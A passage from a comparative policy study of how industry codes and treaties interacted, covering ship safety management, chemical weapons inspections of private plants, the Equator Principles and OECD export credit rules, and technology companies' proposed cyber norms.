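The world lost some 200 ships a year around 1993 and 26 in 2023, according to IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), written by four outside experts. Reported serious casualties, however, rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. These raw counts do not adjust for changes in fleet size or in how carefully companies report. Better ships, navigation equipment and port inspections also improved safety over the same period. The panel notes that most studies have been inconclusive about the Code's own contribution.

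An earlier attempt to measure the ISM Code's effect ran into the same problem. An expert group, whose chair came from the International Chamber of Shipping, decided that it could not use records such as port detentions to separate the Code's effect from that of other rules, so it sent out questionnaires instead. According to IMO's *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005), an overwhelming majority of the replies supported the Code. The group did not trust this result, which did not match its members' own experience, and concluded that people who had benefited from the Code were the most likely to reply.

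The group recommended less paperwork, which people had complained about since at least 2003. Researchers who went on board learned more about the reasons for the complaint. *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (2012), Bhattacharya's study of two tanker companies, found that managers thought their systems robust, while seafarers credited their own experience and skill and found the procedures too generic to help. Seafarers had little say in the procedures because their jobs were insecure and they did not trust their managers. Vandeskog, whose work the 2024 panel reviewed, spent two and a half years on fieldwork aboard eight Norwegian ships and found that many of the crew regarded the system as an imposition.

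Some of the paperwork probably follows from the flexibility that shipowners asked for. A surveyor can measure a hull against a required thickness, but there is no such figure for a management system, so the company documents its procedures and the auditor checks the documents. American auditors of Responsible Care had much the same difficulty. The records can also be false, and the 2024 panel cites research that found widespread falsification of seafarers' hours of rest.

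Oil companies trusted the certificates so little that they developed their own, stricter standards for the tankers they charter. This reversed the usual sequence, since the binding rule came before the private one. The 2024 panel proposed closer supervision of the organisations that issue certificates, audits on board rather than by video, and a way for crews to report breaches to the authorities.

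### What the chemical industry brought to the weapons talks

The Chemical Weapons Convention began with states rather than with a company pledge. States had outlawed the use of poison gas in war in 1925, and in the 1980s negotiators in Geneva were working to ban making and keeping it too. But many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas. A government could hide a weapons programme in an ordinary factory, so a credible ban needed inspections of private industry.

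Chemical companies had reasons to cooperate. Iraq used poison gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and the news that Western firms had supplied some of the materials embarrassed the industry. Companies also feared having to comply with differing national export controls. At a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989, company representatives backed a total ban on chemical weapons and offered to keep working with the negotiators.

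Their most useful contribution was helping with trial inspections. From the late 1980s, several governments held these at working chemical plants, with the owners' agreement, and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The negotiators learned how long a visit took, which records mattered and where an inspector might learn a trade secret by accident. The American association that ran Responsible Care took part in these discussions, alongside its European and Japanese counterparts.

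The companies worried most about confidentiality, because a rival could learn a great deal from a reactor's temperature or the proportions of a mixture. The Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a commission settles disputes over leaks. States wrote the ban themselves, but they drew on the industry's experience of running inspections and adopted some of its conditions.

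### Inside a private plant

Under the Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. This definition covers substances that nobody has invented yet, but an inspector cannot observe intentions. For routine checks, the drafters therefore listed chemicals in three schedules and set thresholds by weight. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as sarin, and a few close precursors. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Most commercial plants fall into the other groups:

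| Group | Example | Company must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Minimum notice | Usual maximum stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | methanol | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

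Three Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower limits, and so do declarations for some plants that make compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

The plant sends its figures to a national office, which forwards them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW selects sites to inspect and notifies the government, whose officials escort the inspectors to the plant. Plant staff first brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then compare the declaration with the equipment, stocks and records, and look for signs of undeclared scheduled chemicals. Plant staff can take samples and photographs for them. The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the government's representatives within 24 hours of finishing.

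Routine inspections cover only declared plants, and a government with a secret programme would not declare its plant. For that case the Convention allows a challenge inspection, in which one state demands a visit to any site in another. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may protect secrets by covering equipment or logging off computers. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection, and it must act within 12 hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The record of routine inspections therefore provides evidence about ordinary companies, but little about governments set on cheating.

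### What each state had to enact

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. The penalties must also cover its own citizens abroad. Each party must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and with other parties. Article VI adds a duty to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes.

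A state that ratifies a treaty without passing a law to carry it out may be unable to provide the inspections it has promised. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors did not reach its commercial plants until 2000. The law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Other countries took longer, and in 2003 the members adopted an action plan because many of them still lacked adequate laws.

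### Harbours, tonnages and trade bans

Neither treaty needed every government to be competent at the outset. A shipowner can register a ship in a lax flag state, but the ship still has to unload, and a moderate number of well-run ports receive much of the world's trade. Chemical production in the 1990s was similarly concentrated in the United States, western Europe and Japan, whose governments already regulated factories.

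Inspectors in both systems also had physical evidence to examine. A ship in port carries its certificate on board, and a chemical plant has tanks, pipes and purchase records that can be compared with its declared tonnage. The ISM Code is weaker in this respect, because inspectors can board the ship in port but the management that the Code regulates is in an office elsewhere. Under Responsible Care, no official could delay a cargo.

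Both treaties also discouraged states from staying outside. Under a 1978 protocol to SOLAS, ports may not treat ships from non-member states more favourably than those of members, so refusing to join does little for a flag state's shipowners. The Chemical Weapons Convention went further by restricting trade. Since April 2000, its members have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Exporters of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members need a certificate from the receiving government.

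Before these restrictions took effect, the American chemical manufacturers' association warned that they could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Industry support was one reason the treaty passed, and it made it harder for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American companies.

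The Convention now has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The trade ban puts pressure on governments whose companies want to sell chemicals abroad, but much less on a government that wants to keep the option of making weapons.

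## Banks' Equator Principles and governments' export credit rules, 1998 to 2026

Pipelines and dams are often built in countries with weak regulators, and unlike ships, they never enter foreign ports where inspectors could detain them. But their owners usually need to borrow, and lenders can set conditions. The Equator Principles, launched by ten banks in June 2003, are a voluntary code under which banks and other lenders attach environmental and social conditions to loans for large projects. Six months later the OECD adopted a Recommendation with similar conditions for government-backed export finance. Governments had been working on their rules since 1998, so they did not simply copy the banks. Both groups took most of the substance from the World Bank Group.

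The Equator Principles grew out of project finance, a common way to pay for pipelines, dams and power stations. The owners set up a new company to build and run the project. Banks lend to that company, expect repayment from the project's income, and have little or no claim on the owners' other assets. If protesters stop construction or a court cancels a permit, the banks may lose their money, so they have a financial reason to ask how a project will affect nearby villages and wetlands.

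In 2006 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the government-owned arm of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, issued its Performance Standards. These eight standards set out how its borrowers should manage the harm a project may do, and cover risk assessment, labour, pollution, the health and safety of neighbours, land acquisition, biodiversity, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. The Equator Principles banks adopted them as their main benchmark the same year.

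### A pipeline loan of $400 million

Suppose three companies want to build a $550 million gas pipeline from a port to inland power stations in a middle-income country outside the OECD. They put in $150 million and ask a group of banks for the other $400 million. The Equator Principles apply because they cover project finance for projects with a total cost of at least $10 million.

The banks first put the project in one of three categories. Category A is for projects that could do significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B is for more limited harm, mostly on the site and easier to repair, and Category C is for little or no harm. This pipeline crosses a wetland and will force 60 households to move, so the banks choose A. The borrower must then pay for an environmental and social impact assessment. Since 2020 the code has also called for assessments of human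 rights and climate risk.

Next the banks decide which standards the project must meet, based on whether the host country is "Designated" rather than on their own judgment of its laws. A Designated Country belongs to the OECD and is listed by the World Bank as high-income. On 1 March 2026, 35 of the OECD's 38 members qualified, all except Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye. In a Designated Country the banks rely mainly on local law. Elsewhere they apply the IFC standards, which among other things require compensation for lost land at its full replacement cost.

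An independent consultant reviews the assessment for the banks and finds that the compensation plan leaves out 20 families who farm without legal title. The borrower writes an action plan to pay them before work begins on their land. The borrower must also consult the people along the route and set up a channel for complaints.

The promises then go into the loan contract as covenants, which are the borrower's undertakings to its lenders. The voluntary code thus creates a legal duty for the borrower, though not for the banks that signed it. If a contractor clears the 20 families' fields in the second year before anyone has paid them, the banks can demand that the company put things right and declare it in default if it does not. They will be reluctant to declare a default, since a half-built pipeline earns nothing with which to repay them. The families cannot enforce the covenant because they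 are not parties to the contract.

An independent monitor reports to the banks while the loan is outstanding. Each bank publishes yearly figures on the loans it has made under the Equator Principles, but names a project only if the client agrees.

If the steel pipe comes from a Swedish mill and a Swedish state agency insures $100 million of the loan, the OECD's rules also apply. The agency must classify the project because its share is above 10 million special drawing rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $14 million. The governments' rules on disclosure are stricter than the banks'. Since the pipeline is in Category A, the agency should publish the project's name and location, and require the impact assessment to be public, at least 30 days before it commits. This gives other people time to comment while the agency can still refuse.

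### Governments started five years earlier

An export credit agency is a state body, or a private company acting for a state, that lends to foreign buyers of its country's exports or insures the banks that do. If one agency requires an impact assessment and another does not, a buyer may order from the second agency's country. Governments therefore had a commercial reason to agree on common conditions, and the Recommendation still lists reducing trade distortion among its aims.

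In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) traces the rules back to the mid-1990s, when some countries began applying environmental guidelines to their own agencies. Members agreed a Statement of Intent on the environment in 1998 and agreed in 1999 to exchange information about larger projects. By 2001 they had drafted a full set of "Common Approaches", but two members would not agree to it, so the majority decided to apply the draft voluntarily from the start of 2002. After another round of negotiation, the Council adopted a Recommendation in December 2003.

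The governments' draft was in use more than a year before the banks launched their code. The OECD's *Council Recommendation on Common Approaches on Environment and Officially Supported Export Credits* (2022) reprints the governments' 2003 text, which credits the earlier OECD documents in its preamble and does not mention the banks. Its list of high-risk projects came from a public lender, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

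| Year | Banks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | | Statement of Intent on the environment |
| 2001 | | Draft Common Approaches, which two members block |
| 2003 | Equator Principles, for projects of $50 million or more | First Recommendation |
| 2006–07 | Threshold falls to $10 million; IFC standards become the benchmark | Recommendation extends to social impacts that the applied standards cover |
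| 2012–13 | Code extends to some corporate loans; greenhouse gas reporting | Social impacts gain equal weight with environmental ones |
| 2016 | | Provisions on severe human rights impacts |
| 2020 | Climate and human rights assessments | |
| 2024 | | IFC standards become the default benchmark |

From 2003, export credit agencies had to classify any project in which their share exceeded SDR 10 million, while the Equator Principles applied only to projects with a total cost of $50 million or more. The banks' first version left out many projects that the governments' rules would have covered. In 2006 the banks cut their threshold to $10 million, which brought it closer to the governments', although one figure measures an agency's share and the other a project's total cost. Neither text shows that one group copied the other.

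### Fixed and moving references

The Equator Principles and the OECD's export credit rules both incorporated the IFC's rules by reference. OECD members chose from the beginning to use World Bank Group standards instead of writing a separate set for their export credit agencies, which saved years of drafting. Shared standards also spare borrowers from having to satisfy a different set of rules for each lender, which on a pipeline could mean a dozen.

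The 2003 Recommendation still had to specify which edition of the standards applied, as the solvent treaty did for the storage manual. It used those in force on the day it was adopted, unless members decided otherwise, so later versions of the Recommendation fell out of date. The World Bank adopted new environmental and social standards in August 2016 and applied them to new projects from October 2018, but the Recommendation referred to the old policies until March 2024.

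The OECD's current *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024) combines both methods. The IFC and World Bank standards apply in the edition in force when the Recommendation was adopted, though the OECD's working party on export credits can accept a newer edition without revising the whole Recommendation. The World Bank Group's technical guidelines, which give performance levels for each industry, apply in whatever edition is current when an agency reviews the project. Governments thus kept control of the main duties while letting the technical figures change without their approval.

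The IFC is revising its Performance Standards, according to the Equator Principles (2025), so the working party may soon have to decide whether its agencies should follow the new edition.

The European Union handles a related text differently. The OECD Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, a separate agreement, limits financial terms such as repayment periods. ECA Watch (2012), a network of campaign groups that monitors export credit agencies, describes it as a "Gentlemen's Agreement", but the EU gave it legal force through a 2011 regulation. According to the Council of the EU, each later revision enters EU law through a delegated act, a measure that the European Commission adopts under powers the legislators have given it. The EU has therefore made an informal understanding among governments binding, but it has to act each time the text changes.

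### What did pass from the banks to the states

The banks' influence shows up mostly in how agencies work. The OECD text of 2016 required the IFC standards only for project finance. For other projects, an agency could choose between those standards and the World Bank's. It could justify choosing the IFC's if other lenders with a significant part in the project were already using them, and those lenders were often Equator banks. In 2024, when the OECD proposed making the IFC standards the default for all projects, it cited their increasing use beyond project finance. By lending alongside the agencies, the banks probably helped bring about that change, although the standards came from the IFC, which governments own.

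Some agencies also joined the banks' code. Sweden's export lender, SEK, signed in June 2017 and applies both sets of rules, according to SEK's *Commitments and collaborations*. It closed six project finance deals under the code in 2025. France's Bpifrance Assurance Export signed in April 2025, and the Equator Principles (2026) announced in September 2026 that EKN, Sweden's export credit insurer, had signed too. The Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* lists UK Export Finance among the members that support the steering committee. It also lists Export Development Canada and BNP Paribas as co-leaders of a group choosing topics for the next revision.

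The OECD's 2024 report notes that export credit agencies which have joined the Equator Principles now require climate risk assessments for certain deals, which the Recommendation does not. These state bodies have therefore accepted a duty under a private code before their governments have agreed on it among themselves. The report adds that the 2020 version of the banks' code may inform the next revision of the Recommendation. If it does, climate assessment will be the clearest case of states adopting a requirement from the banks' code.

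Technical guidance has passed in both directions between export credit agencies and the Equator banks. Experts from the agencies wrote a good practice note for environmental and social agents, who handle environmental and social issues for a group of lenders. The OECD's *Environmental and social due diligence* records that the Equator Principles Association endorsed the note in May 2021, and the Association has since updated it. The Recommendation also instructs agencies to share experience with the Equator banks and promote common procedures with them.

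Exporters want the two sets of rules to align more closely, partly because they hope to lighten the governments' rules. In *For a fair, transparent Arrangement conducive to global trade stability* (2025), Business at OECD, the organisation's official business lobby, backs alignment with the banks' code but objects that the draft revision's duties on climate, biodiversity and human rights are too broad. It asks governments to raise the threshold for assessing projects from SDR 10 million to SDR 50 million. It also proposes that agencies accept local law in any Designated Country, as the banks' code defines it. That would be circular, because the OECD's rules would refer to a list that the banks compile partly from the OECD's own membership.

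In March 2024 the OECD planned to finish the broader revision by the end of that year, but in June 2025 it still listed it as work in progress (OECD, 2025). A year later, in *Towards a More Coherent and Competitive Export Finance Framework* (2026), Business at OECD was still asking for better alignment with the banks. The text adopted on 20 March 2024 remains the current one.

### Counting loans and counting complaints

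Between 2017 and 2021, agencies in 24 countries supported exports to 150 Category A projects and 337 Category B projects after an environmental and social review. These exports were worth SDR 76.9 billion (more than $100 billion), or 67% of the agencies' core export credit business. The OECD's earlier *Review of Members' Responses to the Environmental and Social Survey* (2016), which relied on what 33 agencies reported about themselves, found that their practices varied but were "broadly compliant".

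The number of bank deals that closed under the code rose by 25% between 2023 and 2024. This partly reflects how many projects were looking for money, so it is weak evidence of better lending. None of these figures compares the projects with similar ones that other lenders financed, so they cannot show whether fewer families lost land without compensation. A federal register made such comparisons possible for American chemical plants, but there is no equivalent for pipelines and dams in dozens of countries.

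The most direct evidence about conditions at project sites comes from critics. *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), by BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors bank lending, summarises research the group published in 2020 on 37 Equator projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. For 24 of them, BankTrack could not find evidence of both a process for consulting local people and a channel for complaints, and for 16 it found neither. Some borrowers may have had procedures that they did not publicise, but local people are unlikely to get much use from a complaints channel that researchers cannot find. BankTrack also studied nine projects in more depth, and the people affected described the consultation as unsatisfactory.

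BankTrack chose projects that were likely to cause trouble, so its percentages do not describe Equator lending as a whole. The banks could show whether the same pattern holds across all their Equator lending by publishing more, but client consent limits what they disclose. BankTrack keeps its own database partly because the Equator Principles website had deleted older entries.

### Dakota Access

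The best-known dispute over the code concerned the Dakota Access pipeline, which carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe argued that the pipeline endangered its water and that the authorities had not consulted it properly, and thousands of people joined protests in 2016. Equator banks had helped to finance the pipeline. The United States is a Designated Country, meaning that the banks' rules assume its laws are strong enough. The banks could therefore rely mainly on American law, including the procedures that the tribe said had failed it, and did not have to test the project against the IFC standard on Indigenous peoples.

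In 2017 BankTrack and a coalition that included Indigenous organisations began a campaign called "Equator Banks, Act!". They wanted the Equator Principles to rule out new fossil fuel projects and protect Indigenous rights everywhere. BankTrack credits the campaign with bringing about the revision that began in 2018. The version that took effect in October 2020 requires more of lenders in Designated Countries, but it did not end fossil fuel lending, and BankTrack considers the campaign's aims unmet. This account comes from one side of the dispute, though the dates are consistent with it.

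Campaigners have a similar complaint about the governments' rules. Amnesty International's *Review of the OECD Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches* called for a benchmark built on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the main UN human rights treaties. In Amnesty's view, the IFC standards fall far short of the human rights checks that the United Nations expects of companies. The IFC wrote its standards to manage risk in its own loans, and any gap in them passes into any code that cites them.

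### How a bank leaves and how a state departs

Citi, one of the ten founders, left the Equator Principles in 2024, as did Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. The Daily Climate's *US financial giants pull out of environmental standards initiative*, a summary of a Guardian report, mentions growing regulatory pressure on institutions accused of "woke capitalism". The code had 138 signatories before the departures and 126 in June 2026. The Nordic bank Nordea left in April 2026. New members, including Germany's Commerzbank in 2025, have partly offset the losses.

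The other signatories could do little to hold them. The code's website now stresses that each bank decides for itself how to apply the Principles and that nobody may propose a collective boycott of a client or a sector. Competition law limits what banks may do together, as it limited the American chemical association.

When a bank leaves the Equator Principles, the covenants in loans it has already signed remain in force because they are contracts. In the invented pipeline, the company would still owe its lenders the promised compensation plan after one of them left. The bank might drop such covenants from its next loan or keep using the IFC standards privately, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

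A government usually departs from the OECD rules one project at a time. The Recommendation lets an agency support a project that misses the benchmark standards "in exceptional cases". The agency must then report to the other members why the project fell short, why it supported the project anyway and how it will monitor the results. The public sees only aggregated information. ECA Watch criticised the equivalent clause in 2012, and the exception does let any government support a substandard project if it is willing to explain why. A bank that has left the Equator Principles does not have to explain its later loans to the remaining members.

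The rules themselves are harder to weaken because the OECD adopts its standards by consensus. In 2001 that allowed two countries to block the text, but once the Recommendation existed, a government that wanted looser rules had to persuade the others. When the four American banks left the Equator Principles, the United States remained an adherent to the Recommendation, along with every other OECD member. The Recommendation still called on the American export agency to report its projects to the other governments.

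### Answers to the six questions

1. The Equator Principles bind the lenders that sign them, for as long as they remain signatories. Through covenants they also bind borrowers, who can face legal consequences. The Recommendation is a political commitment by OECD governments about their own agencies.

2. Both texts are fairly exact about procedure, with size thresholds, categories and, for governments, a 30-day disclosure period. The IFC standards have more substance than the Responsible Care codes had on results, but the OECD acknowledges that some contain "margins of tolerance". Neither text stops a lender from financing a coal plant, and BankTrack lists several among the projects financed under the code.

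3. Independent consultants check the riskier projects. Each bank must also have its own procedures independently reviewed, on a sample of deals, at least every three years. The Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* makes clear that the code's central office does not verify what banks report or how they apply the Principles. Export credit agencies report their Category A and B projects to the OECD at least twice a year, and the other members discuss them.

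4. A borrower that breaks a covenant may face default. A bank that applies the code badly faces mainly criticism. In 2019, 79 civil society organisations and partners asked for a central complaints body, and the banks' association agreed to consider one, but its chair later ruled it out. A government that departs from the Recommendation has to explain itself to the other members.

5. A bank can leave without the consent of the others. Signatories vote on new versions of the code, and a review that they announced for 2024 has no published timetable. Governments change the Recommendation by consensus. The IFC writes the standards on which both depend, so its shareholder governments have more say over the banks' code than the banks have over the governments' rules.

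6. The largest American banks are now missing from the code. No country outside the OECD has adhered to the Recommendation, although the organisation has invited China, India and Brazil, among others, to its meetings. Exporters complain that buyers can turn to state-backed lenders outside the rules. Romania has reported one Category A project under the Recommendation without having adhered to it.

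## Technology companies and state conduct in cyberspace, 2014 to 2026

Chemical makers and banks made promises about their own conduct, but technology companies, led by Microsoft, also drafted promises for governments to make. They did so because governments spy on and sabotage one another through software, cables and data centres that private companies own, and the companies' engineers are often the first to see an attack and have to repair the damage. Between 2014 and 2018 the companies proposed voluntary norms, a binding treaty and an independent body to name attackers, while governments were agreeing on their own norms at the United Nations. The two sets of norms cover several of the same subjects, but the governments' norms put far fewer limits on the agencies that carry out attacks.

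### Six norms from Microsoft, eleven from the United Nations

In this field, a norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, without the force of law. *International Cybersecurity Norms* (McKay, Neutze and colleagues, 2014) proposed six on Microsoft's behalf. States should not plant backdoors (hidden ways into a product) in commercial technology, and should report software flaws to the maker instead of keeping them secret. They should build only cyber weapons that are precise and that nobody else can reuse, and keep those weapons from spreading. They should avoid operations that could cause mass disruption, and help companies respond to attacks. Microsoft hoped that some of the norms would become customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty.

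The company also had a commercial interest. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, had revealed the extent of American surveillance, and the company needed to convince foreign customers that American software was not part of it.

*From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016) added norms for companies to match those for governments. Companies would not let governments weaken the security of mass-market products, would not trade in security flaws for offensive use, and would send patches to all users, whoever the attacker was. If governments promised not to plant backdoors and companies promised not to allow them, a backdoor would require both to break their promises. The norms did not cover firms that work for a single government and may help build its cyber weapons.

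By then governments had norms too. Experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and agreed on eleven voluntary norms, published in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Three are limits on states' own conduct. A state should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies, in breach of its international obligations. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts. It should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for attacks. Five concern cooperation, information sharing, human rights online, protecting a state's own infrastructure, and requests for help. The other three, on supply chains, software flaws and blame for incidents, overlap with Microsoft's main demands. The experts added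 that none of the norms prohibits anything that international law otherwise allows.

Microsoft published its norms five months after the experts first met, so the company may have influenced them. But governments had their own ideas. According to *The 2015 GGE Report* (Grigsby 2015), the US government had been promoting several of the norms. China, Russia and several neighbours had sent the UN a draft code of conduct in 2011 that already covered supply chains. They submitted a revised version in January 2015.

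### The Digital Geneva Convention

In June 2016 Charney and colleagues still advised against drafting new law until states had more experience with norms. Eight months later Microsoft asked for a treaty, and its president, Brad Smith, made the case in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in war, and Smith wanted an equivalent for peacetime. He pointed to North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and to recent hacking around elections. He argued that technology companies should form a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and helps attack none of them.

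In April 2017, Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* turned the idea into ten clauses. The table compares them with the nearest texts that states had already agreed, with two clauses sharing a row.

| Microsoft's clause | Nearest text from states | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on critical infrastructure | UN norm, 2015 | The UN norm covers only acts that already breach international law |
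| No attacks on systems vital to the world economy, such as cloud services | None specific | Each government decides which systems count as critical |
| No hacking of journalists, or of citizens involved in elections | UN norm on human rights and privacy, 2015 | No mention of elections |
| No theft of trade secrets to help other companies | US–China pledge and G20 statement, 2015 | Little, and states had it first |
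| No backdoors in mass-market products | UN supply chain norm, 2015 | "Reasonable steps" instead of a ban |
| A clear policy of reporting flaws to makers | UN norm on reporting, 2015 | Nothing on flaws that governments keep |
| Restraint in building cyber weapons, and in operations that could cause mass damage | None specific | |
| No spread of cyber weapons | UN supply chain norm, 2015 | States only "seek to prevent" it |
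| Help for companies under attack, and protection of emergency teams | UN norms on emergency teams and requests for help, 2015 | States help other states, not companies |

Microsoft also wanted an independent body to investigate attacks and attribute them to those responsible. The 2016 version resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It would have included government experts from at least the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, from April 2017, describes a non-governmental body of forensic specialists that would investigate only major attacks and publish its findings after peer review. Governments could not veto its reports and would decide only how to respond. On 13 April 2017, however, Smith (2017) still described a "public-private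 group", so the company had not settled how far governments should be involved.

No government put the treaty forward for negotiation. The United States and others preferred to say that existing international law applies online, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlines Cyber Geneva Convention Proposal*, a press report from the same week. *The Digital Geneva Convention* (2019), a law journal article, disputes Microsoft's picture of cyberspace as a place without rules and argues that the company's proposed attribution body overlooks existing legal mechanisms.

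### The Tech Accord and the Paris Call

In 2017 Microsoft's *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace* set out six promises that companies could make, for the industry to discuss. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Facebook, Cisco and Dell, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which has four. Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* summarises these as protecting all customers everywhere, opposing attacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, helping users to defend themselves, and working together on security.

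The final Cybersecurity Tech Accord is looser than the draft. Microsoft had proposed a pledge not to help any government attack "any customer anywhere in the world". The signatories promised not to help governments attack "innocent" citizens and enterprises, which leaves room to argue about who is innocent. The four principles omit the draft's promises to repair products for all users at the same time and not to trade in flaws for offensive use. Signatories promised to report on their progress, but no outside auditor checks them. Apple, Amazon and Google had not signed by June 2018, though membership later passed 150.

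In November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration that states, companies and civil society groups could all sign. Its nine principles cover, among other things, elections, theft of trade secrets, the spread of malicious software and the security of products. They do not oblige governments to give up the software flaws they hold, and they do not create a body to attribute cyberattacks. A similar call on AI safety followed in 2026.

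By February 2021, 79 states and 688 companies had endorsed the Paris Call, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, a paper produced with Microsoft. The United States joined that November, but Russia and China have not. The paper acknowledges that nobody monitors compliance and that the Call has no way to press signatories to follow its principles.

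### From a failed report to a permanent forum

A new UN expert group met in 2016 and 2017 but could not agree on a report. Cuba objected publicly that references to self-defence and the law of war would help turn cyberspace into a battlefield. The General Assembly then set up two parallel groups, another small group of experts and a working group open to all members. Both reached agreement in 2021 and kept the eleven norms, and the experts added guidance on how to carry them out.

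A second open-ended working group met from 2021 to 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the eleven norms and leaves proposals for new ones under discussion. The group's main achievement was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. According to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, the forum runs in five-year cycles that each end in a review conference. Its thematic groups will first meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to the schedule published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

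EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* argues that states used to reach agreement largely because a group's mandate was about to run out, and that a permanent forum has removed that pressure.

The first plenary, in July 2026, also showed how little control companies have over their place in the talks. The rules let a state object to an outside organisation's accreditation, and UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that states had objected to several. Some governments complained that this shut out expertise, while others defended it as a way to keep politics out of the discussions. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account. Microsoft had also asked for a binding treaty, but for a very different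 purpose.

### Supply chains, hoarded flaws and attribution

An attack on the supply chain reaches its victims through a product they trust. In 2020 intruders, whom the United States later identified as Russian intelligence officers, hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and thousands of organisations installed it. Microsoft's 2014 norm would have prohibited this. Under the UN norm of 2015, states should take "reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" and seek to prevent harmful hidden functions. A government can follow this norm by checking its own suppliers while tampering with other countries' suppliers. The closest the UN experts came to Microsoft's ban was in their 2021 guidance, which suggested that states consider national measures against backdoors.

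After SolarWinds, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord asked the UN working group for an explicit rule, because states had clearly not understood the existing norm as a prohibition. Its draft covered operations that compromise commercial products in general use, in particular their update systems, even when the aim was only espionage. It also covered anyone acting from a state's territory. The companies no longer asked for a treaty and described their proposal as voluntary. In 2025 states still kept the norm's 2015 wording. They mostly added advice that suppliers should build security into products from the start and put it ahead of speed to market.

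Policy on software flaws developed similarly, except that a government had the idea before the industry. A government that discovers a flaw can tell the maker, so that it can be repaired, or keep it secret for spying and sabotage. In April 2014 the White House announced that it disclosed newly found flaws in most cases but reserved the right to keep some for intelligence work. McKay and colleagues welcomed the policy and recommended that other governments publish their own. In February 2017 Smith went further, proposing that the treaty require governments to report flaws "rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them". The April clause was weaker and would have required only a clear policy with "a strong mandate" to report.

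The next month the WannaCry ransomware locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 150 countries. Its makers used a flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept for its own use until outsiders obtained and published the code to exploit it. Smith renewed the call for a treaty.

Under the UN norm, states should "encourage responsible reporting" of flaws and share remedies. The norm does not mention flaws that governments hold. The 2021 guidance came closer to addressing these by suggesting that states consider legal frameworks for deciding how to handle flaws. In 2025 states voiced concern about the growing market in intrusion tools, but added that governments could use such tools lawfully. National policies went further. In November 2017 the United States published its procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose, and Britain described its own a year later. Both procedures still allowed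 the government to keep flaws secret.

States did not adopt Microsoft's proposal for an attribution body. The 2015 norm is only that states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution, and each government reaches its own conclusion. The G7 took the same position in April 2017, as Smith acknowledged. Governments have since named attackers individually or jointly, as when the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. The closest existing organization to the one Microsoft proposed is the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit that the company helped to found in 2019, which documents the harm that attacks do to people and services.

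### Why states preferred vague rules

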